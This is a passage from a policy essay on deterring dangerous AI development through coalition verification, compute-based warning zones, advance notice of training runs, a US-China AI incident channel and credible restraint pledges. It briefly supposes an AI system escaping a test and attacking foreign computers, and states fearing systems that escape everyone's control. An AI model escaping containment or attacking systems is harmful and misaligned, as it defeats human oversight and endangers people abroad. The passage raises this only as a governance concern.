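A coalition could publish what it forbids but keep secret how it detects violations, because a rival that knew which signs the analysts look for could remove them. However, an accused state could not answer evidence it had never seen. Sudan was in that position over the Al-Shifa soil sample. In October 1962, by contrast, the United States showed the UN Security Council its photographs of the Cuban missile sites. A coalition could at least agree in advance to show its evidence to a few neutral experts and to tell the accused government which site and activity it suspects.

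A warning zone is a range below the trigger for force in which the coalition asks questions and applies milder pressure. Iran's case offers a little evidence that this can work. According to *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, Western officials told Iran privately that its growing stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent worried them, and Iran slightly reduced the stock between January and March 2024. American air strikes on Iranian-backed militias in February may have influenced that decision more than the warnings did, and the reduction was too small to lengthen the breakout time.

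For training compute, the warning zone would have to be very wide. Suppose it runs from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP. On the assumptions used earlier for cluster limits, a run on 10,000 H100s would spend ten and a half days in the zone, and a run on 100,000 would spend 25 hours. To get a month's warning of the larger run, the coalition would have to raise the trigger for force from 10^25 to about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP. A warning zone based on cluster size gives more time, because the owner needs months to go from, say, 5,000 chips to 10,000.

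Advance notice could provide the missing time. Developers would announce large training runs a month before they start, giving the site, planned compute and general purpose. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches, so that neither would mistake a test for an attack. The MIRI draft agreement requires much more from its members. A state outside the treaty might accept notice alone because it would give away less and would not have to ask for permission.

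Advance notice of training runs helps analysts avoid false alarms, though it doesn't prove that a run's announced purpose is the real one. If analysts can match most large sites to announced runs, they can concentrate on the few that remain. But the notice has to reach the right people. In January 1995, Russian radar crews thought a Norwegian research rocket might be an American missile, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was already open when the rocket turned away from Russia. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had told the radar crews.

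A state could abuse the notice system by announcing dozens of runs it never intends to start, or by describing a general-purpose model as a medical one. The coalition could treat repeated false notices as grounds for demanding an inspection. If a small company fails to give notice, the coalition should respond with no more than a telephone call.

### The American and Chinese channel

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their leaders in 1963, after messages in the Cuban crisis had taken hours to arrive. A similar link for AI is only starting to develop. Axios and Reuters reported that, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The next exchange is due by November.

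The United States and China do not yet use the same name for their talks. According to Washington, both agreed to the term "super intelligence". China's statement of 26 September refers to the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", and Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of the other term. Neither government appears to have put limits on training on the agenda. A common definition of training compute would be a modest first topic. Even if they never agreed on a limit, it would help each understand the other's complaints.

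The incident channel may be more useful in the short term. If an AI system escaped from a test and attacked computers abroad, its government could explain what had happened before the other side mistook it for a deliberate attack. Governments could also use the channel to demand a pause in a suspicious training run. However, a run on 100,000 chips could pass 10^24 FLOP before the officials on duty reached a minister, so they would need authority to order a shutdown themselves.

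### A promise from the leading state

Schelling stressed that a threat includes a promise, because "stop or I will attack" only works if stopping prevents the attack. The threatened state may also worry about what happens if it stops and its rival does not. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could reduce that fear through a strategy they call restraint, in which it commits never to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. The strategy is meant to make a preventive attack on the United States less likely, and they argue that it would serve American interests even if America could win the resulting war.

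Such a promise is hard to believe, for two reasons given by Patell and Guest. First, AI might give the United States so much power that it could break the promise with little consequence. If a president publicly vowed to respect other countries' sovereignty, fear of damaging America's reputation would normally help hold him to it. That fear is weaker if other states can no longer retaliate, and American voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary. Second, intentions change, and so do the people in office. Iran, for example, signed a deal with one American president that the next one abandoned.

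Patell and Guest therefore look for commitments that are hard to fake or reverse. These include writing respect for sovereignty into the rules for how AI models behave, using chips that prevent models from having certain abilities, and changing the law on who can start a war. They describe other ideas, such as holding assets in escrow, as speculative. They concede that no such measure would fully reassure a rival that was certain the United States would gain overwhelming power and wanted to use it. But real governments are unsure whether such power is possible and who would get it, so partial assurance might be enough to keep them from attacking.

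Hendrycks and Khoja assume that states cannot trust a rival with superintelligence. Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja never consider whether a state could earn that trust. If a state could earn even some of it, a rival would have less reason to strike at the first ambiguous sign, and both sides could accept a line with a wider margin for error.

The proposal addresses only one of the two fears behind the threats of force. A promise not to misuse superintelligence will not reassure a government that expects the system to escape everyone's control. That government would care more about whether the United States accepts the same limit on its own training. The United States would struggle to present a threat to bomb foreign sites that train with more than 10^25 FLOP as a safety measure while American companies were training with 50 times as much.
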